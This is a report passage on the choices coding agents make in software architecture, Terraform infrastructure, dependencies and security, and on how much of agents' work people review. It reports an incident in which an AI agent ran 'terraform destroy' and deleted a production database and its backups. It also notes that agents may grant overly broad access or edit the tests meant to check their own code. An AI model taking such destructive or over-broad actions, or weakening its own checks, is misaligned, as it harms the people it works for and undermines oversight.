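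### When measures of structure disagree

OfficeFloor compares less favourably with Spring on SlopCodeBench's erosion measure, the share of complexity that sits in overly complex functions. With only the change request, this share was 12.6% for OfficeFloor and 8.7% for Spring. OfficeFloor scored worse in four of the five conditions, although the difference was statistically clear only with the AI reviewer.

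Sagenschneider's explanation is that the measure doesn't account for where the complex code is. Some rules, such as checking phone numbers, need complicated code wherever it is placed. In the Spring version, 62% of the complexity in oversized functions was in the one class that every new rule had to edit, while the equivalent class in the OfficeFloor version had none. Applying the same formula to only that class gives 20.4% for Spring and zero for OfficeFloor.

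That is a reasonable point about what the measure leaves out, but the narrower version has its own bias, because OfficeFloor's design keeps rules out of that class and so was bound to score well there. Which measure is better depends on whether complexity does more harm in a place that everyone has to edit, and neither measure shows whether it does.

The more concentrated Spring version had better practical outcomes in the study. Changes to it cost $0.15 less on average and took 48 seconds less. A fresh agent reading the finished code also recovered slightly more of the rules. Sagenschneider suggests that 60 changes may be too few for the drawbacks of concentration to appear, or that placement may matter less than software engineers assume. The data fit the second explanation slightly better. Both explanations are about agents reading and changing code, and the firm's developer might find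 a very long function harder to follow than an agent does.

### Established projects

Outside these experiments, agents mostly work on programs whose architecture people have already chosen. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, followed 74 open-source Java projects for the six months before and the six months after they showed signs of using coding agents, and compared the changes with those in 77 similar projects that hadn't visibly adopted agents.

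The outcome was the number of "architectural smells", patterns that tend to make a program harder to maintain. An example is a circular dependency, where two parts of a program rely on each other, so that nobody can change either one alone. After adoption, the number of smells was 1.1% higher than expected, which is indistinguishable from no change. The amount of code was 12.8% higher.

Smells per thousand lines therefore fell by 6.7% in the main estimate, even though the projects had no fewer smells. Suppose a project has 100 smells in 50,000 lines, or 2 per thousand. If it grows to 56,400 lines with the same 100 smells, the rate drops to about 1.8, but its maintainers still face 100 problems. Larsen and Moghaddam warn against reading the lower rate as an improvement.

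The finding is only partly reassuring. The margin of error for the change in the number of smells runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11%, and six months is a short time for structural problems to build up. Counting smells also can't establish whether new code follows the maintainers' intended design. For instance, leaving out a tenant check can violate that design without creating a circular dependency.

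Problems may also appear inside the parts rather than between them. Larsen and Moghaddam cite a study of 806 projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor, in which code complexity rose by 41% and automatic warnings by 30%. They suggest that agents may write more complicated code within each part while respecting the boundaries between parts. Agents' strong tendency to copy neighbouring code would help explain this, because an established project already has boundaries to copy. In a new project, the agent draws them itself, a case that Larsen and Moghaddam's results don't cover.

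## What do agents choose when they set up cloud infrastructure?

An agent with access to a cloud account can also set up the infrastructure a program runs on. Suppose the bookkeeping firm moves its website to AWS, and the developer asks the agent to create storage for the invoices. The agent writes an infrastructure-as-code file that lists each resource, such as a bucket or a virtual server, with its settings. Terraform validates the file, checking that it follows the language's rules and uses only resource types and settings that exist. It then compares the file with its record of what it already manages and produces a plan, which lists everything it would create, change or delete. When someone applies the plan, Terraform makes those changes, and the firm starts paying for any new resources.

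Teams can add more checks before applying the plan. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tests each file against written policies, estimates what its infrastructure would cost and deploys it in a trial environment. The table shows what each check can and can't catch.

| Check | What it can catch | What it lets through |
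|---|---|---|
| Validation | Invented settings, missing required ones | Any wrong choice that is correctly written |
| Plan | Unexpected deletions, if somebody reads the list | A bucket in Virginia, a server four times too large |
| Policy rules | Breaches of rules that somebody wrote down | Breaches of unwritten rules |
| Price estimate | Spending above a stated budget | Waste within the budget |
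| Trial deployment | Resources that the cloud refuses to create | Anything that runs, including access rights that are too broad |

Most of these checks establish only that the cloud provider will accept the file. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) lists four requirements for a correct Terraform file: valid syntax, settings that match the provider's current rules, consistent references between resources, and compliance with the organisation's policies. Only the last concerns what the organisation wants, and only if someone has written those policies down. Khan and colleagues' system likewise depends on the user to supply any limits on budget or data location.

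### Valid files that describe the wrong infrastructure

*IaC Generation with LLMs* (Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a file passes Terraform's checks but doesn't match the request. It used IaC-Eval, a benchmark of 458 requests for AWS infrastructure, each with a human-written specification. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote one file per request without any tools. Of the 458 files, 46 passed the checks but didn't match the specification, 124 passed and matched it, and 288 failed the checks.

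The failed files contained 774 technical errors. In almost all of these (94.5%), the file broke the provider's rules about which resources and settings exist. The most common error was a setting that Terraform doesn't allow, and about 95% of those settings had apparently never existed. These errors waste time but do little other harm, because Terraform rejects the file before it creates anything.

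Intent errors are more dangerous, because Terraform will build the wrong infrastructure without complaint. The researchers recorded 42 of them.

| Intent error | Number |
|---|---|
| The file uses a resource that doesn't match the request | 14 |
| The file leaves out a necessary resource | 12 |
| The file uses an outdated resource | 10 |
| The file uses the right resource with the wrong settings | 6 |

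Choosing the wrong resource or misconfiguring the right one accounts for 20 of the 42 errors (47.6%). Nekrasov and colleagues attribute these errors to failures of contextual reasoning. One request was for "a serverless MSK cluster with 3 broker nodes". MSK is an Amazon service that passes streams of messages between programs, and brokers are the servers that hold the messages. GPT-4o created an ordinary cluster instead, and the researchers suggest this may be because that type is more common.

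The request contradicts itself, however, because in the serverless version Amazon manages the brokers and the customer doesn't choose how many there are. Either a serverless cluster or an ordinary one with three brokers would satisfy only half of the request. A careful engineer would have asked which half mattered. GPT-4o's choice departed from the specification, but nobody can tell whether a real customer would have wanted something different.

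Before running the tests, the researchers had to correct 117 of the 458 specifications because these contained errors or allowed only one way of meeting the request. Some of the 42 intent errors may therefore be further disagreements with a specification. The 47.6% also comes from a small count, so it is only a rough guide to what goes wrong.

### What more knowledge changes

Nekrasov and colleagues then gave GPT-4o information about Terraform's resources. In one version they supplied extracts from the documentation, and in another a structured description of each resource and its required settings. An improved version of the structured description added the optional settings most relevant to the request. The table covers 457 requests, and its last row is derived from the counts in the paper.

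| | No added knowledge | Extracts | Structured | Structured, with optional settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files that passed the technical checks | 37% | 70% | 80% | 84% |
| Share of those that matched the specification | 73% | 75% | 73% | 74% |
| Files that passed but didn't match | 46 | 81 | 100 | 100 |

The added knowledge raised the number of correct files from 124 to 285 in the last version. It also more than doubled the number of incorrect files that Terraform would accept. A developer who relies on Terraform to reject bad files would have caught 86% of the failures without the added knowledge, but only 42% with the last version.

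The flat percentages in the middle row may hide some improvement, because the added knowledge let GPT-4o write valid files for requests it had previously failed, which were probably harder. Among requests where it wrote a valid file both with and without the extracts, it matched the specification significantly more often with them. The structured descriptions brought no clear improvement in the same comparison.

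Newer models make fewer mistakes. Khan and colleagues report that, on the same benchmark, GPT-5 scored 54.9 with retrieved documentation and 74.0 with the full system of checks. As technical errors become rarer, a larger share of the remaining mistakes will probably be ones that Terraform can't detect.

### A default region and an unstated rule

Suppose the firm's owner has promised customers that their invoices will stay in the European Union, but is happy to use Amazon's storage there. Neither the developer's request nor the context file mentions the promise. The agent sets the region to us-east-1, Amazon's name for its data centres in Virginia.

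An agent may choose a region because of instructions that the user never sees. In their cloud experiment, Yang and colleagues told the model to use us-east-1 unless the request specified another region, and to fill in required settings with "sensible defaults". Because the researchers chose the region, the experiment doesn't show what models choose unprompted. But a company that builds an agent could include the same instruction, and it would apply to every customer who doesn't mention a region.

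The file passes validation because us-east-1 is a real region. The plan lists one new bucket, as the developer expected, and she may not know that us-east-1 is in Virginia. The price is within budget and the trial deployment works. A policy rule restricting customers' documents to European regions would block the file, but nobody has written one.

The firm breaks its promise as soon as the first invoice reaches Virginia, and moving the files to Frankfurt later doesn't change that. The agent could have guessed better from the project, since the website's Munich address and prices in euros are good reasons to prefer a European region.

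### Access rights and machine size

The upload page needs permission to add and read files in one bucket. It would work just as well if the agent gave it permission to read, change and delete files in every bucket the firm owns. The page fails with an error message if the permission is too narrow but not if it is too broad, so an agent that keeps adjusting the settings until the page works could end up granting too much access. An agent could choose oversized servers for the same reason, since a server that is too small crashes but one that is too large only costs more.

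*Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) offers some evidence on security. Twelve model configurations from six companies wrote infrastructure files for 100 requests, again in single replies without tools. Shaw ran three security scanners on their 1,196 files and on 634 human-written files from three public repositories. Large files had fewer warnings per resource, so Shaw compared files with similar numbers of resources.

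The models' files had 3.5 times as many warnings per resource as the people's files. The ratio was 4.9 for files with a single resource and 1.4 for files with at least 20, where the difference could be due to chance. About a quarter of the warnings that fitted a named category were about identity and access rights.

The 3.5 ratio doesn't measure the models' defaults, because 52 of the 100 requests asked for something insecure, such as a server open to remote logins from the internet, and a model that complied got a warning. Only 15 requests described a function without mentioning security. The ratio for those was 4.0, but it fell to 2.5 when an outside auditor classified the requests by different rules.

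Shaw's program also undercounted resources in some file formats, which inflated the warnings per resource. In Terraform files, where the count is most reliable, the models' code had 4.6 warnings per resource and the people's had 2.75, a ratio of about 1.7. The models' Terraform files were about ten times as large, and large files tend to have fewer warnings per resource, so a comparison that adjusted for size would probably show a wider gap.

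The people had also written their files for other tasks. To compare agents with engineers directly, researchers would have to give both the same requests, without specifying security or region, and check the results in the same way. None of the studies described here did this, so they can't show whether an engineer would have chosen better. Agents' files shouldn't be judged against perfect ones, since *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) cites several studies in which people's own infrastructure files often broke security policies. The studies described here also didn't measure whether models choose oversized servers.

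### Changing the program and its deployment together

In existing projects, agents seldom create cloud resources. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) examined merged pull requests from June and July 2025 in two datasets of popular open-source projects. About 4.5% of the agents' pull requests changed application code and deployment files together, compared with 3.3% of people's. Most of the agents' combined changes edited the automatic steps that build, test and release a program, and only 7 to 10% touched files that create servers, databases or other resources.

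To test whether including deployment files makes a pull request take longer to merge, the researchers paired each pull request that changed both deployment files and application code with one that changed only application code. Both came from the same agent, concerned the same part of a program in the same family of languages, and changed a similar number of application files. Either both included tests or neither did.

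| | Larger dataset | Smaller dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 687 | 80 |
| Median time to merge, application code only | 3.5 hours | 2.9 hours |
| Median time to merge, combined change | 16.6 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Estimated effect on merge time (95% interval) | ×3.24 (2.55 to 4.12) | ×0.79 (0.38 to 1.67) |
| Combined changes merged without outside comment or review | 43% | 56% |

The estimates also adjust for the number of lines changed and the project's popularity. In the larger dataset, combined changes took about three times as long to merge. The medians were 13 hours apart, but the median difference within pairs was only 50 minutes. Many combined changes were hardly delayed, while some waited a very long time. The smaller dataset shows no clear effect, but it has too few pairs to rule out a moderate one.

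Matching can't remove every difference between the two kinds of pull request. If developers include deployment files mainly when they release difficult new features, the difficulty could cause the delay. The study also excludes pull requests that nobody merged. In the larger dataset, 94.5% of Claude Code's pull requests had no usable list of changed files, so that result provides little evidence about Claude Code.

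The smaller dataset can be used to compare how projects treat agents' and people's changes, but not what agents and people chose. Reviewers formally examined 73% of people's combined changes and 36% of agents', in matched samples of about 80 each. A missed review matters more here than for ordinary code because an agent that edits the automated tests along with the program may have changed the check meant to catch its mistakes. Neither merge times nor review rates show whether the infrastructure suited the project.

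### A cleanup that deleted a database

Some infrastructure choices do harm within seconds. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, a post in his newsletter alexeyondata, Alexey Grigorev describes how an AI agent ran a Terraform command that wiped the live infrastructure behind DataTalks.Club, his platform for data and machine learning courses. He had been using Claude Code to move another of his websites to AWS.

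Claude had advised against running both sites on shared infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware, but Grigorev didn't think separate setups were worth the cost and trouble. Fortune (2026) reports that after a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could no longer distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. The agent was supposed to clean up the duplicates but ended up running "terraform destroy", according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Grigorev. That command deletes everything in Terraform's record. It removed a database with years of course data and the snapshots meant for recovering it. Grigorev eventually got the database back.

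The command was valid and worked as designed. Grigorev would not have chosen it if he had known what it would delete, so the choice departed from both his informed preference and his goals. But his own decisions contributed, because the damage would probably have been smaller if he had followed Claude's advice to keep the sites apart. Terraform also normally lists what it will delete before it starts, but a person can only catch a database on that list by reading it before the agent goes ahead.

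## Are the dependencies agents add riskier than those people add?

A badly chosen library usually does damage more slowly than a deleted database. The bookkeeping firm could install an upload library with a published security hole today and find out a year later, when somebody uses it to read customers' invoices. People also install libraries with published holes, and this is one of the few choices for which researchers have compared agents directly with people.

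### A small gap in frequency and a larger one in repairs

Singla and colleagues studied 33,596 pull requests by agents and 6,618 by people, from a collection of 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. These pull requests contained 117,062 dependency changes in manifest files, 53,277 of them by agents. For each package added or updated, the researchers checked whether the chosen version had a vulnerability that was already public when the pull request was submitted.

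Agents chose a vulnerable version in 924 of 37,574 selections (2.5%), and people did in 659 of 40,110 (1.6%). At those rates, an agent adding 50 packages would choose 1.2 vulnerable versions on average, and a person would choose 0.8. A fixed version already existed for 87% of the agents' vulnerable selections and 83% of the people's.

The vulnerable versions that agents chose were harder to replace than those people chose. Of the agents' vulnerable selections, 36.8% needed a major upgrade to reach a fixed version, compared with 12.9% of the people's. A major upgrade, such as from 1.2.3 to 2.0.0, may change how other code has to call the library, so it can mean rewriting part of the program. Smaller upgrades, such as to 1.2.4 or 1.3.0, normally fix bugs or add features. The table converts the paper's counts into vulnerable versions per 1,000 selections.

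| Upgrade needed to reach a fixed version | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Bug-fix release | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| Minor version | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Major version | 9.0 | 2.1 |
| Other | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| All vulnerable selections | 24.6 | 16.4 |

The major-version row accounts for about 85% of the gap between agents and people, who differ little otherwise. If a major upgrade takes 8 hours and any other repair takes 15 minutes, repairs would take about 76 hours per 1,000 agent selections and 21 hours per 1,000 human selections, even though the agents' selections were only 1.5 times as likely to be vulnerable.

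Agents did no worse on the most serious holes. Their selections brought in 7.7 critical vulnerabilities per 1,000, and people's brought in 7.6.

### Did agents and people do the same work?

Singla and colleagues count only vulnerabilities that were public at the time, so they don't judge anyone with hindsight. But they don't match the pull requests by task, language, project or size, and they give no margin of error. They don't know whether agents and people had similar tasks, and they call the human figures a "contextual baseline".

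People and agents seem to have been doing different work. People's pull requests averaged nearly ten dependency changes, and agents' averaged 1.6. Some of the people were probably doing large maintenance jobs, in which one decision can change dozens of packages.

The overall gap could come entirely from agents and people using different mixes of languages. Suppose both pick a vulnerable version 4% of the time in Python and 1% of the time in JavaScript. If half of the agents' selections are in Python but only a fifth of the people's are, the overall rates will be 2.5% for agents and 1.6% for people, which match the observed rates.

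The age of the projects could explain the repair gap. An agent that adds a package to an old program may have to match the major version the program already uses. If people give agents routine work in old projects, the agents' choices will look outdated mainly because of the projects' age.

The same problem affects another of the paper's results. Agents made 826 changes that fixed a vulnerability and 924 that introduced one, while people made 1,975 that fixed one and 659 that introduced one. A team that assigns its security updates to human developers would produce this pattern however capable its agents were.

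Singla and colleagues propose a benchmark that would give all agents the same tasks in identical copies of a project, with and without a written policy on dependencies. However, they plan to compare the agents with simple rules of thumb rather than with people.

### Why another study found so few additions

Twist and Zhang used the same collection and found that only 1.3% of the agents' pull requests (345 of 26,760) added a dependency. Singla and colleagues' figure of 53,277 is much larger partly because it counts individual changes, and one pull request can add dozens of packages. More than half of those changes removed a package or changed its version rather than adding one. Their study also covers seven package ecosystems, while Twist and Zhang's covers four languages.

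These differences don't fully explain why the studies' counts disagree. About 45% of the agents' changes in the other study were additions, or roughly 24,000, while Twist and Zhang found 2,128. Their search probably missed many in JavaScript and TypeScript. The other study may have counted too many, since a copied manifest can look like a set of new packages. If that happened often, some of the "selections" in the comparison were old choices that an agent or a person had merely moved.

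Twist and Zhang also found that the packages agents added most often were largely tools for testing and development. A vulnerability in a testing tool usually matters less than one in a library that runs on a live website. Singla and colleagues don't separate these two kinds of package.

### Versions chosen from memory

Agents could also end up on old major versions because they recall those versions from training data. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow and asked them to write a version next to each library they used. The models couldn't look anything up. The median version each model gave was released 9 to 31 months before its training data ended. The models also gave the same version of Requests, a library for fetching web pages, 75% of the time. Older releases are more common in training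 data, which would explain both results.

A coding agent can look up a package's current version, but it doesn't always do so. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, wrote 60 one-line feature requests that mentioned no dependencies, ten for each of six package ecosystems. They ran each request three times in Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and in OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The table shows how often the agent's declaration excluded the package's latest release, counting only runs where the agent declared the package.

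| Ecosystem | Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

The main difference is how the version gets into the file. In Python and JavaScript, agents usually ran a command that fetches the latest release and records it. GitHub Actions has no such command, so the agents typed versions from memory, such as version 4 of a component that had reached version 7. Excluding GitHub Actions, the overall rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

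An outdated version isn't necessarily vulnerable, and Sharma and colleagues didn't check whether these were. Some of the old versions were good choices. One project had to run on Java 7, and both agents usually picked an old release of the Kotlin language that still supported it, as a developer who knew about the constraint would have done.

YUL, the tool the paper is named after, checks each declaration before the agent can save it. If the version is outdated or the package doesn't exist, YUL blocks the change and shows the agent what to fix. With YUL installed, 39 of Opus's 42 outdated runs and 52 of DeepSeek's 54 ended on the latest release. DeepSeek sometimes treated the correction as a malicious instruction because the suggested release was newer than its training data. In one run it responded that "v7 doesn't exist". The study measured only which version the agent ended up with, so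 it doesn't show whether the programs still worked or became safer.

Just asking for safe versions may achieve less. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, such instructions did not meaningfully improve the results, but giving the models a set of versions from outside substantially reduced the number of vulnerable ones.

### Why the newest version is not always the safest

On 31 March 2026, an attacker used a compromised account to publish malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript library, on npm. They installed a program for controlling the victim's computer remotely. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) describes this risk as a reason to wait before adopting a new release. An agent that installed the latest axios while the malicious versions were available would have run the attacker's code.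 YUL checks only that a release exists and is the latest, so it could have moved an agent from a safe version to a malicious one.

Since July 2025, projects have been able to make Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, wait a set time before it proposes a new release. Tanaka and colleagues found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories had set a wait, most commonly seven days. The evidence for waiting a week comes from a small sample. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), William Woodruff examined ten attacks and found that eight gave attackers a window of less than a week. *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) argues that this sample can't show what would happen if everybody waited. Fewer early users would then run into the malware and report it, although security companies could still scan each new release.

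Waiting also delays security fixes, but many projects already take much longer than a week to adopt them. In *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), Java projects without Dependabot took a median of 110.6 days to adopt a release that fixed a vulnerability, compared with 10.4 days for projects that had set Dependabot to propose every new version. So an agent that picks a month-old release may leave a project more up to date than its maintainers usually keep it.

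Even the latest release of a library can have known vulnerabilities. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for an ordinary manifest instead of a version next to each library, it left out the version 94% of the time, and they filled in the newest release available. Still, 28% of the tasks included a version with a known vulnerability, compared with 46% when GPT-5.4 wrote most of the versions itself. Both figures are higher than in ordinary projects because the study used only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability.

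A sensible rule for the bookkeeping firm would be to install the newest release that is at least a week old and has no known vulnerabilities, but to skip the wait when a release fixes a serious vulnerability. An agent that relies on memory or always installs the latest version can't follow this rule.

### Packages that don't exist

Models sometimes name packages that don't exist, and an attacker can then publish malware under those names. In an early study of models from 2023 and 2024, an average of 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models didn't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the experiment with five newer models, including one open model, and found rates between 3.6% and 5.0%.

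The models answered in text and couldn't check whether the packages they named existed. An agent that tries to install an invented package normally gets an error and can correct itself, so the danger is mostly limited to names that somebody has registered. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of the new packages contained malware.

### When the agent writes the code itself

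Vulnerability databases cover published packages, so the counts above exclude flaws in code an agent writes itself, such as a login system. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, tested the finished programs instead. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.4, each built the same web application six times, three times with the Python framework FastAPI and three with Next.js. Six requests covered login, file uploads, search, administration, signed messages from another service and production settings. The requests described the features but left the choice of libraries and most security methods open.

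The researchers then ran 33 exploit tests on each application. Of these, 25 checked requirements stated in the requests, and 8 checked for protections that nobody had asked for.

Claude Code used established libraries for passwords and login tokens every time. Codex protected passwords with functions built into Python or Node.js, which is also an accepted method, but in two of its six sessions it wrote the token code itself. The Python version compared signatures in a way that could leak information through timing, and it didn't check which signing method a token claimed to use. Despite these weaknesses, that session passed 92% of the tests of stated requirements, the same as Codex's other two FastAPI sessions. The tests didn't cover timing attacks, so a good score is weak evidence that this kind of code is secure.

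The choice of framework affected the pass rate more than the choice of agent. With FastAPI, Claude Code passed 96% of the stated requirements and Codex passed 92%. With Next.js, Claude Code averaged 73% and Codex 75%, and individual sessions ranged from 56% to 92%. FastAPI comes with several protections that the agents had to write in Next.js. In two of its three Next.js sessions, Claude Code built an upload page that accepted a program file, although the request allowed only CSV and JSON. The same fault on the bookkeeping site would let a customer upload a program in place of an invoice.

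All 12 applications kept users from reaching files outside the permitted folder, three rejected weak passwords, and none limited repeated login attempts. Nobody had requested any of these protections. Ong and Vikati didn't ask people to build the same application, so a typical developer might have left out the same protections.

Scanners found no packages with known vulnerabilities in any of the 12 applications. The agents hadn't pinned the versions, which fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that agents in Python and JavaScript usually end up with current releases. All 12 applications, including those that accepted the program file, would have a perfect record by the measure Singla and colleagues used.

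## How much of what agents decide do people review?

The scanners found nothing wrong with the upload code's packages, but a person reading the code might have noticed that it accepted program files. She might also have asked why the invoices were going to Amazon. Researchers have measured how often people look at agents' changes, in one company and in public repositories, and compared this with reviews of people's work or reviews from earlier years. None of the studies asked reviewers what they would have chosen, so the figures show how many chances people had to catch choices they would not have made, but not how many such choices there were.

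### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and set no spending limits. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

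Comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading, because the early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues. The researchers instead compared each developer with their own earlier months, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. In simplified form, their preferred model is

log(pull requests) = α + μ + β·A

α is the developer's own usual level, μ is whatever affected everyone that month, and A is 1 in months when the developer used AI and 0 otherwise. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after adopting AI, a rise of 30%, while her colleagues' output rises by 10%. The model credits AI with 1.30/1.10, or about 18%. This assumes that her output would otherwise have followed theirs. Adopters' output was flat in the months before they started, which supports the assumption.

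The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably caused only part of this increase. The researchers estimate a rise of about 12% when a developer adopts AI, growing with accumulated use to 46% by April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose how much to use the tools, and productive developers accumulate more use. Two stricter methods gave average effects of 14% and 18%, but neither was statistically significant.

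The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% estimate is statistically unclear. The extra code therefore went mainly into newer projects, which often have less existing code for an agent to copy and leave more design decisions open.

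### What happened to review

The company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

| Share of pull requests | Before the rise | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
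| A person approved it without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests even though the percentage they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 in April 2026. If the table's shares apply to those two dates, people reviewed 89 of the first 100 and 211 of the later 310. The number with a written comment rose from 39 to 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 99.

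The share of human-reviewed pull requests in which a reviewer commented fell from about 44% to 31%. The median reviewer kept commenting in roughly three reviews a month, while their approvals without comment doubled. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the code carefully, but leaves no record of what they considered.

The main problem seems to have been the volume of code, rather than reviewers approving AI code because they trusted it. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that the AI-authored ones were as likely as the others to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from the first review to the merge. The comparison wasn't randomized, since the company decided which changes to label. Late in the period, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic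 approval.

Careful review didn't speed up either. Among merged changes that received a written comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the rise and about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept pace by carefully reviewing a smaller share of its changes.

### Why flat reverts are only partly reassuring

Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all the company's pull requests. If reduced review had let many broken changes into its software, that share should have risen.

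The researchers estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but the data can't show whether the fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. After merging an AI-authored change, developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week, but they were also more likely to open a new feature, by almost the same amount, so they seem to have been busier in general.

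This is fairly good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, since people notice within hours when a change breaks the login page. It also leaves open the possibility that many of the comments people no longer make were about small matters, which AI reviewers may now handle.

Reverts are much weaker evidence about design decisions. An upload page that stores invoices in Virginia works, so nothing prompts anyone to undo it, and people who didn't consider the region when they approved the page probably won't consider it later. Even a developer who discovers the problem may find it easier to leave the storage where it is, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. If she does move the files, she will probably write a new change rather than revert one from six months ago.

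The study also ended too early for problems that develop slowly to appear. The share of AI-authored changes rose most steeply after November 2025, and the data stop in April 2026. A storage service that becomes expensive after a year, or a program structure that becomes hard to extend, would not yet have caused a revert.

### Public repositories

Open-source projects have no common policy on review, and studies of them appear to disagree. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 pull requests by agents in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars.

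The other 12,975 pull requests had at least one review. AI tools alone reviewed 58.8% of these, people alone reviewed 10.1%, and both took part in 31.1%. (The paper's text gives the last share as 40.34%, but its counts, 4,034 of 12,975, give 31.1%.) People therefore left a visible review on 15.9% of all agents' pull requests.

People may still have looked at the rest. A maintainer can read a change and merge it without writing anything, and the researchers counted silent approvals as no review. By the same rule, people at the company that He and colleagues studied would have reviewed 39% of its changes before the rise, instead of 89%.

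The results also depend on which repositories are studied. In those where both agents and people had submitted changes, 28.9% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, slightly fewer than the 34.5% of people's. People took part in reviewing nearly the same share of each, 30.1% of the agents' changes and 30.8% of the human ones. The wide gap that Soualhi and Suleiman found was in a narrower group of changes, those that also touched deployment files.

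About 26% of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of their comments on human changes. An instruction can reflect a judgement about the code, but it can also just repeat an error message.

A later study, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), found that human review of agents' changes was increasing. It used the full history of repositories in which agents had opened pull requests. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent changes had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the unreviewed share of people's changes, which was steady at about 14%.

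That share counts pull requests, so a few very active projects can dominate it. Suppose one repository merges 900 agent changes without review, and nine others merge ten each and review them all. Then 91% of the changes are unreviewed, although only one repository skips review. If that repository starts reviewing all its changes, the share falls to zero. The actual share may also have fallen partly because more cautious teams started using agents.

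Agarwal and colleagues warn that some of their findings reverse under equally reasonable definitions. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the changes was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as the author. Her review still counts for something here, because the agent is working for her or her employer. But she can't give the second opinion that might have caught something she left out, such as a requirement in a customer contract she has never seen.

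### AI research projects

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield studied 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations working on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when they could detect no AI-written pull requests, with October 2025 to June 2026. By the end, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI.

Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without traces of AI assistance, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, which suggests it comes from a few people who submit many AI-assisted changes.

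The table compares the three studies of public projects. The figures from Duma and colleagues are for the repositories with both kinds of author.

| Study | What counts as human review | No human review, agent or AI-assisted changes | No human review, other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | A written comment | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, merged changes | A review by a person | Over 50%, falling towards 14% | About 14% |
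| Bodkin and colleagues, merged changes | A formal review by someone other than the author | About 28% | About 20% |

The figures in the last column, which cover ordinary changes presumably written mostly by people, range from 14% to 69%. Differences that large must come from which projects were studied and what counted as a review, so a figure for agents means little without the figure for people from the same study.

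In the AI research projects, the share of changes that people reviewed held up better than the attention they gave to those changes. By June 2026, the number of comments people wrote per 1,000 lines in the changes they reviewed had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the others.

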